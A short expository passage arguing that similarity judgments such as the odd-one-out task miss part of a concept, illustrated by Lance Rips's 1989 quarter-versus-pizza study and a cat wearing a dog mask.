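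Even a perfect match would leave out an important part of the concept, because the odd-one-out task measures only similarity, and a thing can resemble one category while belonging to another. In 1989 the psychologist Lance Rips asked people to imagine a round object about three inches across, halfway in size between a quarter and a small pizza. Many said it was more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza, since pizzas can vary in size and coins can't. Similarly, someone who knows that Maynard the cat is wearing a dog mask can truthfully say that he looks more like a dog but is still a cat.
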